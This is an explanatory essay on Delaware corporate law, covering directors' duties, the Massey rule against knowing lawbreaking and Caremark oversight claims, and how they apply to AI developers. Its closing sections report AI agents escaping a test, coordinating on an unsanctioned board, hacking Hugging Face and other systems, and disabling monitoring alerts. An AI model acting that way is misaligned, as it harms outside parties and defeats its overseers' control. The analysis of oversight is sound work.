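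Some places give directors more explicit permission to consider the public. Nevada's corporate statute allows them to weigh the interests of society. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to consider the company's impact on the community and the environment, but as part of promoting the company's success for the benefit of its members (stockholders). Neither law lets an injured member of the public sue the directors for getting the balance wrong.

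### Investors who own the whole market

Large investment funds often hold shares in thousands of companies. If one company raises its profits by damaging the wider economy, the funds may lose more on their other holdings than they gain on that one. James McRitchie, a well-known campaigner for stockholders' rights, based a lawsuit against Meta's leaders on this idea. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, supported him, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

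McRitchie began from the settled rule that directors owe duties to stockholders. He argued that sensible stockholders diversify, and noted that institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. The return on a diversified portfolio depends mostly on the economy as a whole. He concluded that Meta's directors had to run the company in the way best for the economy and avoid creating negative externalities, which are harms, such as pollution, that an activity imposes on other people.

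The complaint drew on press reports about leaked company documents. According to those reports, Meta's own research had found that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company had also changed Facebook's algorithm, which increased engagement but, in the words of an internal memo, made Facebook "an angrier place". The board had pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, which McRitchie contrasted with the $44 billion that Meta spent on buying back its shares in 2021.

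He also alleged a conflict of interest. Mark Zuckerberg owned Meta stock worth about $67.6 billion, and the company required its outside directors to hold at least $750,000 of it. McRitchie argued that these holdings gave them a reason to favor Meta over the economy, so they should have to prove that their decisions were entirely fair. As a fallback, he proposed that the court apply his rule only to companies with an outsized effect on the economy. The largest AI developers would be obvious candidates for that category.

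The defendants agreed that they ran Meta to increase the company's own value and replied that the law required them to. On April 30, 2024, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery dismissed the case without a trial. He held that directors owe duties to stockholders only as investors in that company, because stockholders have entrusted its directors only with the capital they put into it.

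No Delaware court had stated this explicitly, so Laster inferred it from assumptions in earlier rulings. Many Revlon noteholders probably still held shares too, yet the Delaware Supreme Court did not let the directors consider their interests as noteholders. When one public company buys another, an investor with equal stakes in both cares little about the price, since one holding gains what the other loses. Yet courts always ask whether the seller's stockholders got enough, and never consider whether they also own shares in the buyer. Courts also treat directors' shares in their own company as a sign that their interests match those of other stockholders, which is the reverse of McRitchie's theory.

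He called externalities "a serious concern" but doubted that the proposed duty would be a good remedy. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that an investor with shares in every company in an industry would profit if the companies all produced less and charged more, which would leave consumers worse off. For AI developers with the same large investors, such a duty might slow a dangerous race, but it might also encourage them to keep prices high.

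Laster thought regulation was a better tool than corporate law. Delaware is a small state whose companies can reincorporate elsewhere, so it cannot easily regulate the country through its corporate law. Founders who like McRitchie's approach can adopt it in their company's charter, and Laster suggested wording that would direct the board to manage the business for the benefit of diversified investors.

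McRitchie claimed that directors who follow the ordinary rule cannot consider wider harm. Laster rejected this as a caricature, because a company that becomes a pariah by damaging the economy will struggle to create lasting value for its stockholders. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) objects that the opinion's broad wording could still cast doubt on a board's freedom to reduce such harm voluntarily. A careful reading supports that freedom, as long as the directors think the company will benefit.

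### Profitable lawbreaking

Directors have no such discretion over whether to obey the law. The principle is best known from the litigation over Massey Energy, the coal company whose mine exploded in 2010. In 2005 its chief executive, Don Blankenship, told mine superintendents to ignore any request to do anything other than "run coal", such as building ventilation structures. Days later he wrote that he had not meant to put profit ahead of safety. In 2008 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a fire that killed two miners.

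In *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, Strine (2011) reasoned that because the Delaware statute lets people form corporations only for lawful business, directors who knowingly have a company break the law for profit are disloyal to it, even if the plan makes money. Directors can lobby to change a law they dislike, but they must try in good faith to comply in the meantime.

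Some economically minded scholars have defended the opposite view, which treats a fine as the price of an activity. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel wrote in 1982 that managers should violate some economic regulations when it pays to do so. Laster remarked that this argument would get an F in a class on Delaware corporate law. If a statute requires an AI developer to run a safety test that costs $50 million, the board must order the test even if the fine for skipping it is $5 million. Even a weakly enforced AI safety statute therefore somewhat constrains directors who know about it.

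The principle covers only knowing violations, and proving knowledge is difficult. Strine declined to predict that Massey's stockholders would win at trial. Independent directors have less to gain from lawbreaking than managers do. Even the theory against Blankenship was in some tension with itself, because it meant that he had sought profit by knowingly risking the destruction of a profitable mine. An AI company's directors could likewise argue that they would never risk their own company's survival. That defense would be much weaker if they had skipped a test they knew the law required, because skipping it would itself be the violation.

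Other jurisdictions may be more lenient. Allen Matkins' *What Vice Chancellor Strine Got Wrong In Massey Energy Co* discusses an essay by the law professor William Moon, who calls Nevada and the Cayman Islands, where Alibaba is incorporated, "corporate lawbreaking havens".

### An invented example: harm that outsiders bear

A hypothetical AI developer is a conventional Delaware corporation worth $200 billion. Releasing its new model now would add $3 billion to its value but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm. The company could pay at most $200 billion of that before it ran out of money. Other listed companies would bear $400 billion, and everyone else the remaining $400 billion. For simplicity, the example ignores any benefit to users beyond the $3 billion.

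| Who is counting | Gain from release | Loss in a disaster | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company | $3 billion | $200 billion | Gain of $1 billion |
| An investor owning 1% of every listed company | $30 million | $6 billion | Loss of $30 million |
| Society as a whole | $3 billion | $1 trillion | Loss of $7 billion |

Under the stockholder-value rule, the board should judge the release by its expected effect on the company, which is positive on these numbers. The directors may still decide to wait, because the expected gain is only half a percent of the company's value and they could reasonably refuse to risk the whole business for it. They might also distrust the 1% estimate. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster precisely enough to tell 1% from 1.5%, and above 1.5% release would lose the company money on average. The business judgment rule would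 protect an informed and honest board whichever way it decided.

The directors would breach their duty if they concluded that release was better for the company, all things considered, but refused to release only because society would lose $7 billion. That would be bad faith, so exculpation would not protect them. A stockholder would still have to prove their motive and show that the delay had cost the company money.

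Suppose the board is selling the company for cash. One bidder plans to release the model immediately and offers $201 billion. The other would hold it back and offers $200 billion. If both offers are equally certain to close, *Revlon* points to the higher one. The departing stockholders will no longer own shares that a disaster could devalue, so the board cannot justify accepting the lower price by citing the danger to the company.

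Under *McRitchie*, the diversified investor has no claim against the directors for its expected loss of $30 million. Had McRitchie won, the directors would have had to count the harm to other listed companies, and release would have looked like a mistake. But his rule would have protected the public only when release also happened to be bad for diversified investors. If other listed companies bore $50 billion of the harm and the general public bore $750 billion, the diversified investor would expect to gain $5 million from the release, while society would still expect to lose $7 billion.

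If a statute forbade the release until an outside laboratory had tested the model, the Massey principle would require the directors to wait for the test, even if the fine were trivial and they were confident that the model would pass. Without such a statute, they could lawfully release it despite the expected loss to society.

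## When does failing to watch for danger become a breach of duty?

The Massey principle applies to directors who know that their company is breaking the law. After most corporate disasters, the directors say they did not know. Delaware courts hold them liable for that ignorance only if they acted in bad faith. Directors act in bad faith if they make no real effort to keep the board informed about the company's central legal risks, or if they see clear warnings and knowingly do nothing. A suit on either ground is called an oversight claim, or a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about payments to doctors.

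### From *Graham* to *Caremark*

Delaware law originally required directors to do very little to watch for wrongdoing. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), stockholders argued that the manufacturer's directors should have found out that its employees had broken federal antitrust law. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, holding that directors did not need to set up "a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing unless they had some cause for suspicion.

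Caremark International provided treatments such as infusion and growth hormone therapy through about ninety branches. Federal law prohibits health care companies from paying for referrals of patients on Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programs. Caremark paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of those doctors prescribed its products. In 1994 prosecutors alleged that one Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone drug. The company pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud, and its fines and reimbursements came to about $250 million. Stockholders sued to recover that money from the directors.

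The parties settled, so the court had to decide only whether the settlement was fair. The settlement required no payment from the directors, and Caremark mainly promised better controls, including a compliance committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, approved these modest terms because the claims were weak. Lawyers had regularly reviewed Caremark's guide to contracts with doctors, and an outside auditor had found no material weakness in the company's controls.

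But Chancellor William Allen also used the opinion to narrow *Graham*. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that brings important information to the board in time, and that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. The modern duty comes from this opinion, although the directors would very probably have won the case.

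### Why the claim requires bad faith

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006), a case about AmSouth bank's failure to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags, the courts' term for clear warnings of illegality or serious harm. Either way, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

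AmSouth's stockholders admitted that the board had seen no red flags, so they had to argue that the board had no oversight system. They lost because the bank had a compliance program that reported to the board. The program had failed to catch a fraud, but a system can fail even when directors act in good faith.

These claims are very hard to win because plaintiffs must prove bad faith. But exculpation covers only carelessness, so it does not protect directors who acted in bad faith. Directors who knowingly decline to monitor a dangerous product can owe the company everything it lost as a result.

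### Blue Bell and mission-critical risk

Almost no oversight claim survived a motion to dismiss before 2019, according to Legal Dive, a trade publication. That year the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made only ice cream. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria bacteria in its plants had killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production and needed rescue financing that greatly diluted its stockholders' stakes.

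In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the company pointed to its food safety manuals and to regulators' inspections of its plants, but the justices focused on what the board itself had done. According to Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019), the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no procedure for bringing concerns to its attention. It also alleged that managers had received increasingly serious warnings about contamination before the outbreak, but that the board's minutes did not mention them.

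According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court held that a plaintiff can support an inference of bad faith by showing that a board made no effort to inform itself about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation". Lawyers now call such an issue a mission-critical risk, meaning one so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it. Food safety clearly qualified at a company whose only product was food. A conglomerate has many more legal risks, and it is harder to say which ones its board must monitor itself.

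The ruling only allowed the suit to continue, and the case did not go to trial until February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reports that a company executive testified that Blue Bell had found possible listeria contamination in 2011, and that its chief executive at the time had stopped further testing and sold the ice cream anyway. The testimony is most damaging to the former chief executive, who had already pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over the outbreak. The directors have to explain why the board had no way of learning about such a decision.

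The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described the directors as very likely to win, but reported that their testimony about how the company handled red flags had caused the court some concern. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### Drug trial data at Clovis

Directors who have a reporting system must also pay attention to the reports it produces. Clovis Oncology was developing a lung cancer drug on which much of its value depended. Under the rules of its clinical trial, a tumor counted as having responded only if a later scan confirmed the result. Stockholders alleged that managers had inflated the published figures by including unconfirmed responses, and that the board had received reports showing this and done nothing. The share price collapsed when the true results came out.

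In October 2019 the Court of Chancery let the claim proceed (the opinion is on the Delaware Courts website). Clovis's board had a system for following the trial, so the plaintiffs could not argue, as in Blue Bell, that the directors had failed to set one up. They argued instead that the directors understood the trial's rules and consciously ignored evidence that managers were breaking them.

### Boeing, before and after

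Boeing's directors have faced two major oversight suits over aircraft safety. Morgan Zurn decided the motions to dismiss in both, first as a judge on the Court of Chancery and then as a visiting justice from the Delaware Supreme Court.

The first suit against Boeing's directors followed the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the oversight claims proceed on two grounds, that the board had no proper safety reporting system and that it had ignored red flags. The second suit came after a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet in January 2024, causing minor injuries to eight people. Zurn dismissed that suit in August 2026.

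| | Before the two crashes | Before the door plug accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board committee | No committee had responsibility for aircraft safety | The audit committee and a specialist aerospace safety committee shared it |
| Time on the agenda | The board set aside no regular time for safety | The board discussed safety at every meeting |
| Reporting line | Managers chose when to raise safety and what to say | Both committees reported regularly, and the audit committee received a yearly report on compliance risks |
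| Response to warnings | After the first crash, the board left the plane in service and did not investigate its safety | Managers told the board about defects and what they were doing to fix them |
| Result | The directors settled for $237.5 million | The court dismissed the suit |

The first column follows the allegations that Zurn accepted in 2021, and the second relies mainly on *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and colleagues. JD Supra, a website for lawyers' articles, called the first settlement "staggering".

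Courts therefore look for a committee clearly responsible for the main danger, regular time for it on the full board's agenda, a reporting line that does not let managers decide what the directors hear, and minutes. Stockholders can often obtain board documents before they sue, and Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) points out that if those documents don't mention something that would help the directors, a judge may infer that it never happened. A board that discussed safety for an hour without recording it could look as if it had not discussed it. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) also advises boards to have a process for fixing the problems that reach them.

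Boeing had all this by 2024, but its manufacturing was still poor. Workers had removed four bolts from the door plug to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. They kept no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the work. A later audit by the US Federal Aviation Administration identified 97 alleged violations.

The plaintiffs took most of their red flags from the board's own safety reports. Zurn replied that "If everything is a red flag, then nothing is." A warning counts as a red flag only if the directors saw it and it was so clear that ignoring it would imply a conscious disregard of duty. It must also concern wrongdoing similar to what later caused the harm, not an ordinary business risk. Zurn added in the Delaware opinion that directors are not liable "merely because a general risk materialized".

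The most difficult evidence for the directors was about "stamping", in which workers certify each finished step and document the removal and replacement of parts. Reports from 2022 and 2023 disclosed years of noncompliance with the stamping rules, which sounds similar to what went wrong with the door plug. Zurn found that the reports did not require the board to act because managers were already working on the problem, even though they had made little progress.

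A board could exploit this reasoning by hearing the same bad news every year without acting on it. But the opposite rule would be worse in one respect, because directors would have a reason to ask for fewer frank reports if each one could later help a plaintiff. Zurn's approach protects the flow of information to the board but involves little scrutiny of what directors do with it.

Even with a good reporting system, directors cannot let known lawbreaking continue until it is convenient to stop it. In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), stockholders of Regions Bank alleged that its directors had learned of illegal practices and let them continue for about a year and a half while the bank looked for ways to replace the revenue. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick let the suit proceed. Yim and colleagues see that deliberate choice of profit over compliance as a critical difference from the Boeing case, though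 they think McCormick took a broader view of directors' liability than Zurn did.

### Officers have a duty of oversight too

In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers have a duty of oversight too. Stockholders of McDonald's had accused its former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment at the company and of harassing employees himself. Officers usually have to monitor only their own area, though they should report an obvious danger elsewhere. As with directors, plaintiffs have to prove that the officer acted in bad faith.

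The court later dismissed the McDonald's case because the board had tried to fix the company's culture. An officer's job also limits the duty. In September 2025 the court let claims proceed over the oversight of regulatory compliance at Teligent, a drug maker, but not against the chief financial officer, whose core responsibilities did not include compliance with drug regulations, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. Under the same approach, if an AI company ignored a legally required safety test, its head of safety would be a more natural defendant than its head of finance.

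### Legal risk and business risk

SolarWinds sold software that companies and government agencies used to manage their computer networks. In 2020 it emerged that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update that as many as 18,000 customers installed. Stockholders alleged that a board committee had received only one briefing on cybersecurity in the period before the attack, and that the full board had not discussed the subject for more than two years.

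The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in September 2022. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for a company like SolarWinds and thought the board's oversight poor. But criminals had attacked the company, and the plaintiffs had not identified a law that the company itself broke. The directors had also made committees responsible for the risk, and the judge did not consider the directors' conduct bad faith, however badly those committees did the work.

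Courts have long treated business risks differently from legal ones. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit accusing Citigroup's directors of ignoring signs of trouble in the market for risky mortgages, because the business judgment rule protects decisions about how much business risk to take. In *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial* (2026), the court added that the oversight duty concerns compliance inside the company and does not require directors to detect misconduct by third parties, even when the company has a lot of money at stake with them (Sultanian, 2026, *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*).

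*Splitting Caremark's Atom* (2026) argues that this is narrower than what Allen had in mind. Allen wrote that a reporting system should cover both legal compliance and business performance. According to the article, later cases generally require plaintiffs to show both that the company broke the law and that the violation concerned something central to its business. Directors are therefore seldom liable for failing to monitor either trivial violations or lawful activities that could ruin the company.

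This distinction makes regulation very important in these suits. Detailed safety rules govern food, drugs and aircraft, so plaintiffs could point to violations at Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing. Without such rules, a board that pays little attention to a serious danger may be in much the same position as SolarWinds's directors. No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

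### The Meta trial

An oversight claim against the directors of a large public company first reached trial in July 2025. The claim concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion for privacy violations. Stockholders wanted Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders to repay the company for that payment and other costs.

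The plaintiffs made two main claims. The first, the oversight claim, was that the defendants had let Facebook repeatedly violate users' privacy, including in breach of a 2012 FTC order. The second was that the directors had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. This is a more conventional loyalty claim, because it accuses the board of spending the company's money for one person's benefit. The defendants answered that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook and that the company had since invested more than $8 billion in its privacy program, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court*.

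The trial opened on July 16 and was due to last eight days. On the second day, after one day of testimony, the parties told the court they had settled. The terms became public in November. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reported that Meta would receive $190 million, compared with the $8 billion stockholders had once sought. The board also agreed to new policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblower protection. The court approved the deal in 2026, and insurers are covering the payment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

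The $190 million is less than 4% of the FTC payment. The settlement did not resolve whether the directors had breached any duty. Because the case combined an oversight claim with a claim of favoritism, the amount is a poor guide to what the oversight claim alone was worth.

These cases settle partly because directors' and officers' insurance often pays for a settlement but may not pay after a court finds deliberate misconduct. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) suggests that Blue Bell's leaders went to trial partly because they lacked this insurance. Blue Bell's $60 million settlement in 2020 came from a separate suit over the same outbreak, and a judge ruled in December 2025 that the settlement did not end the *Marchand* claims.

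### Has the doctrine grown too large?

The threat of an oversight suit has grown. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) observes that one now follows "virtually every corporate fiasco", and calls the doctrine one of the most important in corporate law but one of the least articulated. Suits are also more likely to survive a motion to dismiss. Courts have allowed at least ten to proceed since 2019. Besides the suits over Blue Bell, Clovis, the Boeing crashes, McDonald's, Regions Bank, Teligent and Meta, these include claims against leaders of an auto parts company over its financial reporting, the drug distributor Cencora over suspicious opioid shipments, and the real estate firm eXp over alleged sexual assaults by its agents. Cencora's case settled for $111 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026).

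No court appears to have ordered a public company's directors to pay damages on an oversight claim after a trial. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, examined every Delaware oversight decision since 1996 and concluded that courts rarely impose liability. By "oversizing", Shiman means that the doctrine's reputation exceeds its legal effect. Companies have changed how their boards work to avoid this rare liability. Shiman repeated the argument in a September 2026 CLS Blue Sky Blog post that begins with the Meta trial.

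Both accounts can be right, since a claim does not have to win at trial to cost a company's insurers $100 million or more. The ten surviving claims are also unrepresentative, because most involved deaths, crime or sexual abuse, along with unusually damaging evidence about what directors or officers had done. A board that takes the basic steps and keeps records of them faces little risk, particularly after Zurn's second Boeing ruling. The doctrine probably influences boards more through lawyers' advice than through damages.

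The Blue Bell ruling could change this by showing what evidence is enough to prove bad faith after a full trial. It will come at an awkward time for Delaware, which is trying to stop companies from moving to Texas and Nevada. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Bloomberg Law before the trial that the court might set the standard "at such an extreme level that it has no real bite".

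## Does the duty of oversight reach the dangers of advanced AI?

No Delaware court appears to have decided an oversight claim about AI by early December 2026. Lawyers at the firm Akerman, writing sometime after May, said in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that there were still no final decisions. The existing cases suggest that the duty reaches the dangers of advanced AI mainly where a company breaks a law. Until recently few laws addressed those dangers, but California and the European Union now have some in force. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computer systems. These incidents give some idea of what a claim against an AI developer's directors would look like.

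### Dangers that break no law

Many harms from AI are already illegal, such as when a hiring tool discriminates or a developer collects personal data without permission. Directors must try in good faith to monitor for such violations if the risk of them is central to the business. But American law has no general rule against training a model that can evade its developers' control or help someone design a weapon.

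Suppose researchers at a conventional Delaware company warn its board that the next model may evade their control, and the directors decide that being first to market is worth the risk. Under the reasoning in the Citigroup and SolarWinds cases, this is a decision about business risk, and the business judgment rule protects the board. Directors who never heard the warning because no one on the board was responsible for the subject might also escape liability if the company broke no law.

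A court could still extend the duty. In a 2011 case about Goldman Sachs, the Court of Chancery left open whether directors can ever be liable for failing to monitor business risk, but said that even if they can, judges should not decide how much risk a company ought to take. A plaintiff would therefore have a stronger case against a board that paid no attention to a catastrophic risk than against one that studied the risk and accepted it.

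Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), written for companies that use AI, points out that regulation is too "fractured" to give boards a baseline of compliance. Directors may therefore doubt that they have done enough, but in court the lack of rules mostly helps them, because a plaintiff has no violation to plead.

### Rules that plaintiffs could use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, for example because a model helps create a biological weapon or evades its developer's control. The main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute does not cover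 models trained with less computation, even if they are dangerous.

Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it uses only internally. A company can normally ignore its own safety policy without breaking the law, but a large developer that departs from its published framework violates SB 53. The Massey principle against knowing lawbreaking would therefore apply to a board that let managers skip a test the company had promised in its framework.

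In Clovis, the rule that managers allegedly broke came from the company's own clinical trial plan, but it mattered legally because drug regulation depends on such plans. SB 53 could give AI safety policies similar legal weight, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since a framework that commits a developer to very little is hard to violate.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of large developers | Maximum penalty |
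| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
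| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers in August 2026 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Signed on September 29, 2026; voluntary | Hire an outside auditor, form a safety team and adopt internal controls | None |

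The penalties under the two state laws are tiny for companies of this size. Violations matter more in an oversight suit than those amounts suggest, because directors who knowingly allow one can owe the company for all the resulting losses, including lost business and legal costs. The EU act allows far larger penalties, but it largely exempts research and testing done before a model is put on the market, so it helps less with accidents involving unreleased models.

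SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the accord has no clear penalties, sets no date for finishing the audits and does not define the "critical areas" that the controls must cover.

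Breaking the accord would not in itself be illegal, and the accord has no penalties, but its committee meetings could still affect stockholders' claims against directors. If an auditor tells a committee that the company's test environments are insecure, the members can no longer say they were unaware of the problem, and stockholders may later obtain the minutes. That could make it easier to bring a claim that the directors ignored warnings. The same meeting would also help the directors rebut a claim that the board had no oversight system.

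### The EU act and deference to directors

Montagnani and Passador (2026), two law professors at Bocconi University in Milan, think the EU's AI Act may affect directors in a subtler way. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, they acknowledge that the act does not regulate boards or create fiduciary duties, but argue that it weakens a premise of the business judgment rule, which is that the decisions directors approve are mainly their own. Boards increasingly rely on software that they cannot understand or question properly. The act expects companies to document such systems, anticipate their risks and keep people in charge of them, which makes it more obvious when a board has simply accepted the software's answer.

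Montagnani and Passador would keep judicial deference where AI informs human judgment, but not where it replaces that judgment. Otherwise, they write, the rule risks protecting "not discretion, but abdication". They also worry that companies could produce the paperwork the act requires without exercising actual oversight. The same criticism applies to Delaware, where a committee, a regular agenda item and good minutes do much to defeat an oversight claim.

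The article is about companies that use AI to make decisions on matters such as hiring and credit. AI developers have a similar problem if their models help run or grade the safety tests on which directors rely. Section 141(e) of the Delaware statute protects directors who rely on officers, employees and other people chosen with care, and an AI system is none of these. A board would be safer relying on a named employee who had checked the system's work.

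Montagnani and Passador's argument is less useful for winning damages in Delaware. A board that accepts an AI system's conclusions too readily has probably been careless, and exculpation covers carelessness. The argument would matter there mainly if a director knew that nobody had checked the conclusions and chose not to ask.

### The first AI suits against directors

Stockholders sued directors over AI development in 2026, but the two main suits concern training data, not catastrophic risk. Alphabet stockholder Phil Rosen filed *Rosen v. Pichai*, a derivative suit, in federal court in San Jose, California, on November 11. The defendants are 13 directors and officers, including chief executive Sundar Pichai and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

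Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) describes allegations that Google trained its models on pirated collections of books, images and other works. The suit also alleges that Google extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech without the notice and written consent that an Illinois privacy law requires. Rosen calls this "an unlawful business strategy" and wants damages for Alphabet and better oversight of its compliance with copyright and privacy law.

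The suit also makes a red-flag argument. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that Rosen accuses the board of ignoring signs of unlawful training despite a "tidal wave of litigation". The complaint lists copyright suits against Google going back to July 2023, a $100 million settlement of an earlier biometric case and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

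These lawsuits show that the directors had reason to know about the legal risk. They are weaker evidence that the directors knew the company was breaking the law, because the law on AI training is unsettled. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. That probably explains Rosen's emphasis on piracy. The voiceprint claim has a clearer legal basis because the Illinois statute specifies the steps a company must take.

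In August a stockholder brought a similar derivative suit against Apple's directors and executives, also in a California federal court. The stockholder alleges that they knowingly used copyrighted material to develop the company's AI services, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. Apple is a California corporation, so a ruling on its directors' duties would have little bearing on Delaware law. Neither court appears to have ruled on the merits.

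Both suits follow a familiar pattern, in which a company allegedly breaks an existing statute, other people sue it, and a stockholder then blames the board. It would be harder to bring such a suit over a model that endangers the public.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attackers used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes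 after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Hugging Face said that they had accessed five customer datasets.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between July 30 and September 9. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Anthropic judged this behavior reckless but found no attempt to conceal it.

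California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used an insecure environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI's agents had allegedly been escaping and misusing other organizations' resources for weeks, but the company says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

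According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

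### What a plaintiff could show about the boards

No court has considered whether a director of either company breached a duty over these incidents. California's suit names no directors and rests on consumer protection and public nuisance law. The rest of this analysis applies existing Delaware cases to company reports and unproven allegations.

A plaintiff would first need to identify a legal violation, which is hard to find here. The companies' own systems carried out the break-ins, which puts the companies in a worse position than SolarWinds, whose directors could blame outside criminals. But the main federal law against hacking punishes intentional access, and nobody has shown that anyone at either company intended the attacks. SB 53 treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there are no reports that these break-ins did.

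Two other parts of SB 53 fit better. One covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The other part requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. California alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If that monitoring was part of the framework OpenAI published under SB 53, its absence could violate state law.

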